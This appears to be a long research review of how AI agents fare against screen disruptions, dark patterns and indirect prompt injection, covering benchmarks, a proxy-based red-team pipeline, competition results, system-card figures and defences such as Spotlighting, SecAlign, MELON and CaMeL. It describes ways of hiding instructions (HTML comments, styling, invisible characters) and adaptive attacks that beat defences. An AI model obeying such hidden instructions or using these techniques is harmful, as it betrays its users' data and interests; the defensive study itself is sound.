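UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 18.1% of the disrupted tasks on average. The published figure of 18.7% also includes undisturbed tasks. Pop-ups, resolution changes and login checks each cut its success rate by more than half, while marks and subtitles made little difference. One percentage point is about four tasks, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

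The six general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, completed only 4% to 11% of tasks even without disruption, so their small losses in percentage points don't show that they were robust.

Sun and colleagues measured recovery only by task completion, but their examples from UI-TARS-1.5-7B show how recovery failed. The model clicked pop-ups unnecessarily, even when the button it needed was visible. After a resolution change, its clicks landed beside their targets. While it was creating a file, an accidental click opened a menu, and it turned to the menu and abandoned the file. It also attributed a window's closing to its own last action when something else had closed it. Without a network connection, it kept trying the same kind of action until it ran out of steps.

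The improved agent uses a retrained version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B in two roles: one chooses the actions, and the other, called the onlooker, describes changes on the screen and checks for faults before the task begins. The improved agent completed twice as many tasks with pop-ups as the original. However, its training tasks came from the same benchmark, so it may do less well with unfamiliar disruptions. It also improved on login checks, but the onlooker can request a restart when it detects a fault. Although restarting may be sensible, it removes the obstacle and so doesn't show that the agent can work around it.

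### Interruptions the agent can recover from

In *ENVS*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (June 2026) introduced OSWorld-Noisy, which uses only interruptions that an agent can overcome in a few actions. This rules out, for example, a login check for which the agent has no password. A notification may appear, a dialog may open, or another window may take the focus. The interruptions never type into the agent's window or change the files that determine whether it succeeded. Each of the 300 test tasks has one interruption, of a kind withheld from training.

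Zhou and colleagues tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B and four retrained versions of it. ARPO is a form of reinforcement learning, while ENVS searches for successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. A task counted as completed if at least one of eight runs succeeded:

| Agent | No interruption | One interruption |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ARPO, trained without interruptions | 26.7% | 23.7% |
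| ARPO, trained with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS, trained without interruptions | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS, trained with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The number of tasks the original model completed fell from 68 to 61, a much smaller drop than pop-ups caused for the same model in AgentHijack. The milder interruptions probably explain part of the difference, and so does the scoring. If an agent's chance of completing a task fell from 50% to 25% per run, a user who ran it once would face that full drop, but its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs would fall only from 99.6% to 90%.

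The agents evidently recovered from many interruptions, since they still completed most of the tasks they could do when uninterrupted. The benchmark doesn't record whether they dismissed a dialog, waited for it to go away or never noticed it. Training with interruptions helped very little, as the ENVS agent trained with them completed only two more tasks under interruption than the one trained without them. The agent trained with interruptions completed 88.4% of the 86 tasks available for training, but only 5.1% of the other 214.

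### Rescaling a model's layers

Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, tried to make models resist pop-ups without retraining. Their method takes a band of middle layers and multiplies the weights of the attention heads and the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, by a constant, usually about 1.1. Multiplying a head's query and key weights by 1.1 makes its attention scores about 21% larger, which widens the gaps between them. For example, two tokens with attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27 would instead have 0.77 and 0.23.

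The researchers compared Qwen2-VL-7B's attention when it closed a pop-up and when it didn't. The clearest differences were in layers 21 to 26, but strengthening those layers made the model worse. They then tried other bands and found that layers 7 to 18 worked. In the experiments on injected commands, too, the layers where the failure was visible were not the best place to correct it.

The main test used 2,400 screenshots with 12 styles of pop-up, and the model succeeded only if it chose to close the pop-up. LaSM raised Qwen2-VL-7B's success rate from 18.9% to 66.4% when the pop-up was irrelevant to the user's request, and from 14.8% to 68.3% when it was related. LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B started higher and gained 13 and 17 percentage points, respectively.

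Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to close the page if nothing on it was useful worked better, with success rates of 96.3% and 92.7%. Adding LaSM to this instruction brought both rates close to 100%. The test favored this instruction because every screenshot contained a pop-up and closing it was always right. In real use, a pop-up may be a legitimate prompt to save a document or confirm a payment the user wants, and LaSM isn't designed to distinguish these from hostile ones.

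The constant also has to suit the model. In one test, Qwen2-VL-7B closed 29% of pop-ups with a constant of 1.05, 95% with 1.10 and only 16% with 1.30. Much larger or smaller values made its output incoherent. LaSM also helped newer agents less. On the pop-ups from Ma and colleagues, it raised MAI-UI-8B's success rate from 15% to 30%, compared with 8% to 85% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

The gains were smaller still on whole tasks. Yan and colleagues took 224 recorded phone tasks that the OS-Atlas-Pro-7B agent could complete without error and added one pop-up at the top of the screen in each. The agent completed 42 tasks (18.75%) without LaSM and 68 (30.36%) with it. LaSM raised the share of pop-ups the agent closed from 19.6% to 41.9%, but the agent failed some of the tasks in which it closed the pop-up because it made mistakes at other steps.

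### Dark patterns

Shops and social networks have long used misleading designs, known as dark patterns, to steer people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) gives the example of a shop that adds a service to a customer's basket, hoping the customer will pay for it without noticing. An agent could find the right product, make no wrong clicks, and still pay for the added service at the checkout. A test that only checked for the product would count this as a success.

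*DECEPTICON* (2025) tests web agents on 100 dark patterns on saved copies of live websites and 600 generated ones on test sites. It compares their effects on agents and people, and examines whether existing defences help. The paper argues that the abilities that make agents more useful, such as better reasoning and planning, may also make them easier to manipulate.

The pop-up results in *MIRAGE-Bench* fit this idea loosely, since some of the stronger models were misled more often than the weakest. The decoy icons showed the opposite pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the hardest to mislead. Both patterns could hold, because sharper perception helps an agent tell two icons apart but doesn't help much when the agent reads an offer correctly and finds it persuasive.

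### Weak perception or a lost goal

The best way to tell these causes apart is to make perception easier and see whether the failure goes away. When given a list of actions, GPT-4o chose the pop-up's button more often, but SeeClick's failures largely went away. The misplaced clicks after a resolution change and most of the errors with decoy icons also look like perception failures, because the agent was still trying to do what the user had asked.

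An agent that abandons a file to explore a menu has lost track of its plan, even if it reads every menu item correctly. Errors caused by pop-ups that repeat the user's request are harder to classify, because the agent may still be pursuing the right goal and wrongly believe that the pop-up will help achieve it. That is a mistake about who put the button there, so better visual perception alone wouldn't correct it.

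Newer agents are better at finding the right target. Decoy icons made GUI-Owl-7B miss the target on 52% of screenshots, compared with 29% for its successor, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. Progress on whole tasks is less clear. In AgentHijack, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed more tasks than the earlier UI-TARS-7B-DPO when there were no disturbances (24.2% against 16.2%), but fewer when there were pop-ups (10.3% against 13.1%). Both UI-TARS models are small and date from 2025, so the strongest agents of late 2026 may resist pop-ups much better.

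## How red teams test for both patterns

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. To test an agent, the team gives it an ordinary task, adds a hidden instruction or distracting content to the material the agent will read, and records what the agent does. The two kinds of test need different comparisons because only an instruction gives the agent something specific to obey.

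### A test on ordinary websites

Many companies let their agents open only a list of approved sites. Most benchmarks put their injections on mock pages, which such an agent can't reach, and a team that adds the mock pages to the list is no longer testing the setup the company uses. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *IPI-proxy*, describe a tool that avoids this problem. It is a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the agent and the web, and it alters pages on their way to the agent. A trial has five steps:

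1. The agent requests an approved page, and the proxy forwards the request unchanged.
2. The site returns the page. The proxy checks that the address is within the scope of the test, that the page is HTML, and that the session has not reached its limit on injections.
3. The proxy takes the next test instruction from its library. It hides the instruction in an HTML comment, hides it with styling, or works it into an ordinary paragraph, and inserts the result at one of six places between the page's head and its footer.
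4. The agent receives the altered page and carries on with its task.
5. If the agent obeys the instruction and contacts a server that the team runs, the server logs the request, and the team counts the attack as successful.

The library contains 820 instructions from six published benchmarks. Combining these with three disguises and six positions gives up to 14,760 combinations. Because the team can vary the instruction, disguise, and position separately, it can find out which of them matters for a given agent.

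Before the first trial, the team needs permission and a clear scope. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues intend their tool for authorised tests, security research and checks on a tester's own agents. To set the scope, the tester enters a pattern that page addresses must match, such as one company's documentation pages. Without a pattern, the tool matches every address. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues call their default settings conservative, but this one seems risky for a tool that rewrites web traffic.

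The proxy doesn't change the real site, so other visitors see the normal page. But the agent's tools may still be live, so a hijacked agent could send a real email or make a real payment. Zscaler avoided this by testing its payment agent without real money. In a simulated environment, the team can also start each trial from a fresh copy, as *SecPO* (2026) describes for its tests on AgentDojo, so that an email sent in one trial can't affect the next.

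The team also has to decide where an attacker could plausibly add text, because a proxy can insert it even in places that only the site's owner can edit. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) allow injections on web pages only in advertising banners, since many sites sell that space to outsiders. They criticise AgentDojo for putting an injection in the main text of a harmless person's website. An agent that obeyed this injection could reasonably have believed it was following the owner's wishes.

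The user's task has to make it clear that obeying the injection would be wrong. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose harmful actions that resemble the agent's job but clearly go against the user's interests. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

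IPI-proxy's server log is a useful marker of a successful attack because it doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did. Any data the agent sends goes only to the team. An empty log is harder to interpret, because the agent may have resisted the instruction, never received it, or had no way to contact the server. A closer view of the agent's tool calls, which Chen, Toyoda and colleagues list as future work, would help to tell these cases apart. Their paper describes the tool's design and doesn't report how any agent performed.

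### Controls for hidden instructions

To show that an injection changed an agent's behaviour, the team needs a clean version of the same material, like the control documents in Liu and Ming's PDF tests.

Clean versions are not always available. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains no harmless emails. Kawasaki and Lee therefore had a language model rewrite 272 of the attack emails, leaving out the injection and keeping the rest. This gives closely matched pairs, but the rewriting may have tidied up the attackers' prose, so a detector could do well by recognising the difference in style.

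Gupta and Tembey used the same layout for clean and injected prompts so that the layout would not reveal which prompts were injected. They acknowledge that this layout may mark the boundary between task and content more clearly than an agent's normal context does, so their results may not carry over to long agent runs.

The team should also record what the agent's tools passed to the model, as Saxton did with his page about bin collections, because a tool may remove the instruction before it reaches the model. In the earlier example of the ticket reseller, the attack worked in 9 of 200 trials, or 4.5%. If the extractor removed the instruction in 100 of those trials, the model followed 9 of the 100 instructions it received, or 9%. The whole system's rate could then rise from 4.5% toward the model's 9% with an extractor that removed the instruction less often.

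Red teams also need to define a successful attack in a way that excludes replies that merely mention the injection. One of Gupta and Tembey's test documents is a support conversation in which a client demands that an assistant turn off its logging. A model asked to summarise the conversation should mention that demand. Gupta and Tembey therefore did not count quoting, describing, translating, warning about or refusing an injection as obeying it. Searching the replies for words from the injection would have counted some good summaries as successful attacks.

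When the attacker wants the agent to take an action, code can often check whether it did. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses AgentDojo's method, which compares the simulated environment before and after the run and needs no language model as judge. For example, if the attacker wanted a payment, the code checks whether it was made. This avoids arguments about wording, but an all-or-nothing check can miss an agent that started to obey and then made a mistake in the final step.

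### Controls and measures for distraction

Distracting content can make an agent lose a lot of time without causing it to fail. Task success is the obvious measure when the team compares runs with and without such content, but it doesn't capture that lost time.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared runs on the same cases with and without irrelevant records. The records led an agent using a DeepSeek model to make 1.65 more calls for information on average. The increases were 0.67 for a GLM model and 0.33 for a Qwen model, though the Qwen result could be due to chance. The probability that the agent went on to act fell by only about 2 percentage points for DeepSeek and GLM, so a test that measured only this probability would have missed most of the effect. The comparison covers only cases that the agent completed under both conditions, which leaves out any run that the irrelevant records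 prevented from finishing.

*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark in which agents arrange rides, shows how much a success rate can leave out about an agent's behavior, even without distractors. It compares the agent's number of tool calls and conversational turns with a human reference. One agent searched for five wrong places before it used the destination it already had. Another asked for the same address three times after the user had twice told it to handle the booking.

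Efficiency measures can also mislead. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) adds irrelevant tools to the list an agent chooses from. With one method of filtering the list, agents had the lowest success rate (84.4%) when the extra tools were premature, but they also made the fewest wrong calls (0.39 per task) and used the fewest tokens (1,002). With near-duplicate tools, success was 90.6%, with 0.42 wrong calls and 1,111 tokens. Some agents may have used fewer tokens because they stopped before finishing, so a team needs to consider efficiency and success together.

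Red teams need to count extra actions separately from task completion. In *No More, No Less (2026)*, agents working at a command line often acted on a distractor and still completed the main task, so a test that scored only the task would have passed them. The agents were also 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to act on a distractor when a useful clue for the task appeared beside it. Moving a distractor to another part of a file may therefore change the result, even if its wording stays the same.

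Recovery is harder to define. *When Tools Fail* (2026) developed two measures of it for faulty tools. The recovery rate counts sensible responses to a fault, such as retrying, finding another route, or giving up on an impossible task, whether or not the agent completes the task. The recovery cost compares the number of tool calls the agent makes after the fault with the fewest it could have made, on a scale from 0 for the shortest route to 1 for a failure to recover. Both could be useful for testing distraction, since the screen-interruption benchmarks scored recovery only by task completion.

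### What the main benchmarks test

Benchmarks let researchers compare agents on the same tasks. The four older ones in this table differ a great deal in what they ask an agent to do:

| Benchmark | Setting | Size |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | An agent reads a simulated tool output | 1,054 attack cases |
| AgentDojo | An agent works through tasks in simulated applications | 97 tasks, 629 attack cases |
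| WASP | An agent clicks and types on mock websites | Fixed pages with injections |
| LLMail-Inject | An assistant reads emails | 208,095 attacks from 839 participants |

InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools a user might need with each of 62 tools an attacker might want the agent to use. Each case covers a single step, so the test measures whether an injection changes the agent's next action but not whether the agent would complete a longer attack. It also has far more attacks than harmless inputs. When Kawasaki and Lee left out one of the user tools, they had 992 attack samples and only 16 harmless ones, which is a small sample for estimating false alarms.

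AgentDojo tests agents on whole tasks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to read the file before sending the money. According to *PI-Hunter* (2026), AgentDojo's workplace-chat agents can also browse the web, and its email agents can also manage calendars and files. Researchers can report how many user tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved.

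Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads. In the rest, an agent could plan its steps from the user's request and stick to them. Such an agent would look both safe and useful on this benchmark, but it might fail at less predictable work.

WASP tests agents that operate a website through its buttons and forms. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues report that attackers at least partly succeeded in most WASP trials, even against leading models. This result is a useful warning, but it includes partial successes, so it can't be compared with a rate that counts only completed attacks. WASP also uses fixed pages, so it can't show how an agent would behave on a company's own approved sites.

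The attacks in LLMail-Inject came from a contest in which participants adapted them to an email assistant, so they are more varied than a set of stock phrases. But they all targeted the same kind of assistant, so an attack that failed there might still work on a coding agent.

These benchmarks mostly measure harm that follows soon after the agent reads the injection. An attacker could try to plant something in an agent's long-term memory that affects its work weeks later. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks that extend across sessions or attacks that take effect only after a later trigger.

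### When an agent should follow outside instructions

A checkout page may tell a shopper to log in first, and a shop may email a code that the shopper has to enter. An agent that ignores these instructions can't complete the purchase. Li and colleagues built the AgentDyn benchmark because older benchmarks contain few helpful instructions like these, so a defence can score well by blocking every instruction it finds.

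Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks includes at least one helpful outside instruction that the agent has to read to finish the task. The tasks cover shopping, work on GitHub and everyday errands. They average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has about 33 tools available, compared with 20. Li and colleagues paired every user task with every attack in the same group, which gave 560 attack cases.

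One of their results shows why a test needs to measure how much useful work the agent completes, as well as how often attacks succeed. Without a defence, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 37.8% of the time. Adding a detector from ProtectAI lowered the rate to 0.9%. But the detector couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, and the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack fell from 53.3% to zero.

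Where an instruction appears can matter more than its wording. In an example from Li and colleagues, an instruction in a site's own controls deserves more trust than the same words in a customer's review. A detector that examines only the words cannot tell the two apart.

One weakness of AgentDyn's setup is that Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. They did this because the agents often stopped to ask, which lowered their scores. This change made the runs easier to score, but asking the user can be the right response to an unexpected instruction. A deployed agent that asks might be safer than its AgentDyn result suggests.

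The tasks may also be less open-ended than they sound. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts them by how much the user's request leaves unspecified, and classifies 18 of the 60 as fully specified. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, since even a precise product order can require a login code the user never mentioned.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

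1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To say what a rate means for an attacker who keeps trying, a developer has to report the number of attempts as well.

A test with no successes leaves some risk too. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

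So with 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The team can roughly estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a single success. OpenAI similarly warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

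These calculations assume independent trials, but red-team trials often aren't independent. Running one weak injection 300 times reveals little about whether a better one would succeed. AgentDyn's 560 cases combine only 60 user tasks and 28 attacks, so they provide less information than 560 unrelated cases would.

Averages can hide differences between tasks in the same way. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of working on half of an agent's tasks and no chance on the other half, for an average of 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one random task will succeed about 43% of the time, because repeated attempts don't help on half the tasks. If the chance were 1% on every task, the attacker would succeed about 63% of the time.

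Distraction tests need a slightly different calculation. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks on clean pages and 74 when the team adds clutter. The net loss of six might come from 10 tasks that the agent completed only on the clean pages and 4 that it completed only on the cluttered ones. If clutter had no effect, each of those 14 tasks would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen about 18% of the time. The team couldn't rule out chance from this result, but it could if the proportions were the same across 1,000 tasks.

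### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every agent. Other researchers can repeat it easily, but developers can also train their models on its attacks. Li and colleagues ran a standard attack from AgentDojo and focused on somewhat older models, because newer ones had probably been trained on such widely used attacks. They concede that their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models.

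In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the agent responded and tries a different attack. *SecPO* describes a fixed test and an adaptive test on AgentDojo. The fixed test uses one standard attack. The adaptive test tries each candidate attack in every location that the attack task allows, and each try runs the agent's whole task, which may take several model turns and tool calls. Because this takes a lot of compute, researchers usually have to limit the number of tries. An attacker who can make more tries might find an attack that the test missed.

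An adaptive test still shows better what a determined attacker could do, and Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have beaten defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. A fixed test is better for checking whether an update made an agent worse, because the attacks stay the same between versions.

### What public competitions found

Competitions add many human attackers with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Over 62,000 of these attempts (about 3.4%) got a model to break a policy. The attempts included direct attacks by a user and indirect ones. When a selected subset of the attacks was tried once, it produced violations for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, it produced violations for nearly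 100% of the behaviours on most models.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection, with a prize pool of $40,000. It had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with ordinary tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 successes.

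Every model lost at least sometimes, but the rates varied widely:

- Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. Participants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. Participants beat it in all 37.

Success rates also varied by type of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on screen-operating agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, was most vulnerable when operating a screen, with a rate of 16.2%.

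Attackers saw the conversation before writing the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages they would usually lack in practice. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. That seems right for an average attacker, but a more skilled group might have raised the rates.

The counting rules also affected the success rates. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met this requirement.

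Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. So attacks developed against a weak model may be a poor test of a strong one. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten, which is a good reason to run each attack more than once.

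A few participants can shape such results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely effective family, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person hadn't entered, several models would have looked safer.

### Results in developers' system cards

Developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the results reflect the model more than the finished product. Despite these results, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

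OpenAI updated the system card for its GPT-5.6 models on August 3. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. The gap suggests that resistance to a hostile user doesn't fully carry over to hostile content, though the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

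An earlier card shows how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. VentureBeat reports these results for Claude Opus 4.6 from a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026:

| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
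| Graphical interface, extended thinking | On | 200 | 57.1% |

If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. The measured 78.6% is well below that. Either some scenarios were much harder than others, or later attempts were too similar to those that had already failed. A developer therefore has to measure the success rate for many attempts rather than calculate it from the rate for one.

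The 0% attack success rate in coding is encouraging but doesn't prove that the agent is immune. If it came from 200 independent trials, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic allowed 200 attempts in each of many scenarios.

OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 78.6% shouldn't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, while Anthropic's is the chance of at least one success in up to 200 attempts. The companies also used different environments, and probably attackers of different strength. Anthropic has used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, in its evaluations, while OpenAI built its own. An attacker trained on one company's models may be less effective against another's, and safeguards can also change the result.

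The same model can get very different scores on different tests. In the competition, 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. AgentDyn's standard attack succeeded against it in 20.6% of cases, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected competition attacks, 45% worked on it.

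## What defences achieve and what they leave open

An email containing hidden instructions can do harm only after software prepares its text, a model reads it and chooses an action, and a tool carries out that action. Developers have built defences for each of these stages. Many defences block nearly all the attacks in a standard benchmark but fail against an attacker who adapts to them. Restricting what the agent can do works better against such attackers, but the agent then completes fewer tasks.

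### Cleaning the text

The simplest defence removes text that a person wouldn't see. *ResumeShield* (2026), which protects software that screens job applications, works in four stages. It keeps only what a browser would display, deletes invisible Unicode characters and replaces look-alike letters, cuts phrases that resemble instructions, and wraps the rest in markers that label it as data. It leaves a note at each cut phrase so a reviewer can check the decision.

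A cleaner has to determine which text is visible before it discards the styling, because plain text doesn't show which words were hidden. Khodayari and colleagues suggest treating invisibility as a warning sign, so a cleaner that doesn't delete hidden text could at least label it.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how much cleaning helps. They built 6,200 imitation social-media pages and had models answer questions from them. The table shows how often the models followed an injected instruction:

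| Where the instruction was | No defence | Hidden HTML removed | Unicode cleaned | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

Each kind of cleaning works only on the kind of hiding it targets. The results in the last column also reflect a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite the retrieved text, so they can't be attributed to cleaning alone.

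The defences had only small drawbacks. Removing hidden HTML added 31 milliseconds to a typical response of about one second, and cleaning Unicode added 5 milliseconds. The share of questions the system could answer fell by about 2 percentage points. Deleting invisible characters may cause more problems in languages that use them to join letters.

About half of the remaining failures came from commands in the visible text of the page. A cleaner can remove these only by judging what the text means. *SPILLWAY* (2026) tries to do this with fixed rules that cut instructions to the agent and any claim that a payee's bank account has changed. It cleans the text as well as blocking harmful actions because a model that has read an injection may keep following it and neglect the user's task, even after the harmful action fails. The rules are crude. One matches the template that the benchmark uses for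 its attacks, and the bank account rule would presumably also cut an honest notice from a supplier.

### Marking untrusted text

Another approach leaves the text in place and shows the model where it came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, each with a warning to the model not to obey the marked text. The software can put markers around a document, put a special character between all its words ("The^museum^opens^at^ten"), or encode the whole document, for example in base64.

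With GPT-3.5-Turbo, markers around the document roughly halved the attack success rate. Putting a special character in every gap between words cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and encoding the document cut it to zero. The special character did no measurable harm on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at its tasks, though GPT-4 could mostly still do them. All the attacks were requests for a single keyword, so the experiment provides little evidence about more persuasive injections.

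In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested Spotlighting and 11 other published defences, adapting their attacks to each defence. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Spotlighting marks text from untrusted sources, but the model still has to disregard the instructions in that text.

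### Training the model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the model to disregard hidden instructions. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains models to prioritize instructions from more trusted roles. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* that OpenAI uses it in the GPT-5 series.

StruQ and SecAlign are public methods for training a model to ignore instructions injected into its data. StruQ trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. SecAlign shows the model two responses, one that answers the user and one that obeys the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. After training, neither method needs a second model at each step. But a company that rents a closed model usually can't retrain it, so it has to rely on the developer.

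AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta's version of SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues raised that rate to 96% with their own attacks, and their attacks on StruQ worked in every case they tried.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues audited SecAlign and StruQ on three fairly small models. Their attacks used inside information from the model's training, on the principle that a defence should survive an attacker who knows more than real ones do. Attack success rose from near zero to as much as 96% for SecAlign and 100% for StruQ. The 96% for SecAlign isn't equivalent to the 96% on AgentDojo, because an attack in the audit only had to make the model start its reply with a chosen word, while an attack on AgentDojo had to make the agent take harmful actions. Some of the audit's attacks also worked on a separately released model whose training the testers had not seen, so the weaknesses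 did not depend only on inside access.

Training against embedded puzzles has a similar limit, since its benefits may not extend to unfamiliar side tasks.

### Checking the text and the actions

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. It works with any agent. Nasr and colleagues got past three classifiers (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Their attacker could see the classifier's score after each attempt, which a real attacker often can't. But many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office notices, and a classifier strict enough to catch those would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

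Detectors that use the model's attention weights don't rely on an injection's wording, but Kawasaki and Lee found that the best-known one performed close to chance on AgentDojo. Any detector must also be able to stop the agent, because a model can recognise an injection and still follow it.

MELON checks actions instead of text. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the agent is about to forward it. MELON runs the step again, replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarise the tool outputs. The second run doesn't include the user's request, so if the agent again tries to forward the inbox, the email must have prompted the action, and MELON flags it.

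MELON's second run doubles the cost of running the model. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time with attacks that didn't use knowledge of how it works, and 95% of the time with that knowledge. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't catch a false statement in the agent's reply. If the user had asked the agent to follow the email's instructions, the correct action might appear in both runs and set off a false alarm.

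### What the adaptive tests measure

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. These figures do not give the chance that one malicious email will work, because the attackers had plenty of computing power, could try many times and learned from the results. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how much effort that would take.

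Human attackers did even better than the automated attacks. A contest with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 69 on MELON. Together, the participants succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

A weak defence can still be useful because most attackers put in little effort. Most known injections on the web reuse a few dozen templates, so a simple filter could catch many of them. Nasr and colleagues recommend classifiers as a limited part of a broader defence. However, a filter's good score on old attacks is not enough reason to give an agent access to a bank account.

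### An email agent with full access

Suppose a museum employee asks her agent to summarise this week's emails about a school visit and send the summary to her colleague Tom. The agent can search her mailbox and send email to anyone. One email about the visit, sent by an outsider, contains a hidden instruction to send the staff contact list to an outside address.

1. The agent searches for emails about the visit and finds six, including the outsider's.
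2. The software adds all six to the model's context.
3. The model chooses its next action after reading the hidden instruction. If it obeys, it looks up the contact list and sends it.
4. The email tool carries out the request, because the employee has given the agent permission to send email.

Cleaning, marking, training and classifiers all make the model less likely to choose badly at the third step, but if it does so anyway, nothing else stops the attack.

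### Separating planning from reading

CaMeL removes that choice from the model that reads the emails. It builds on a proposal by Willison to divide the work between a model with privileges and a model in quarantine. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works, and the museum employee's request would go like this:

1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the tools, but none of her emails. It writes a short program: find the emails about the visit, have them summarised, and send the result to Tom.
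2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the emails.
3. A second model reads them and writes the summary. It has no tools.
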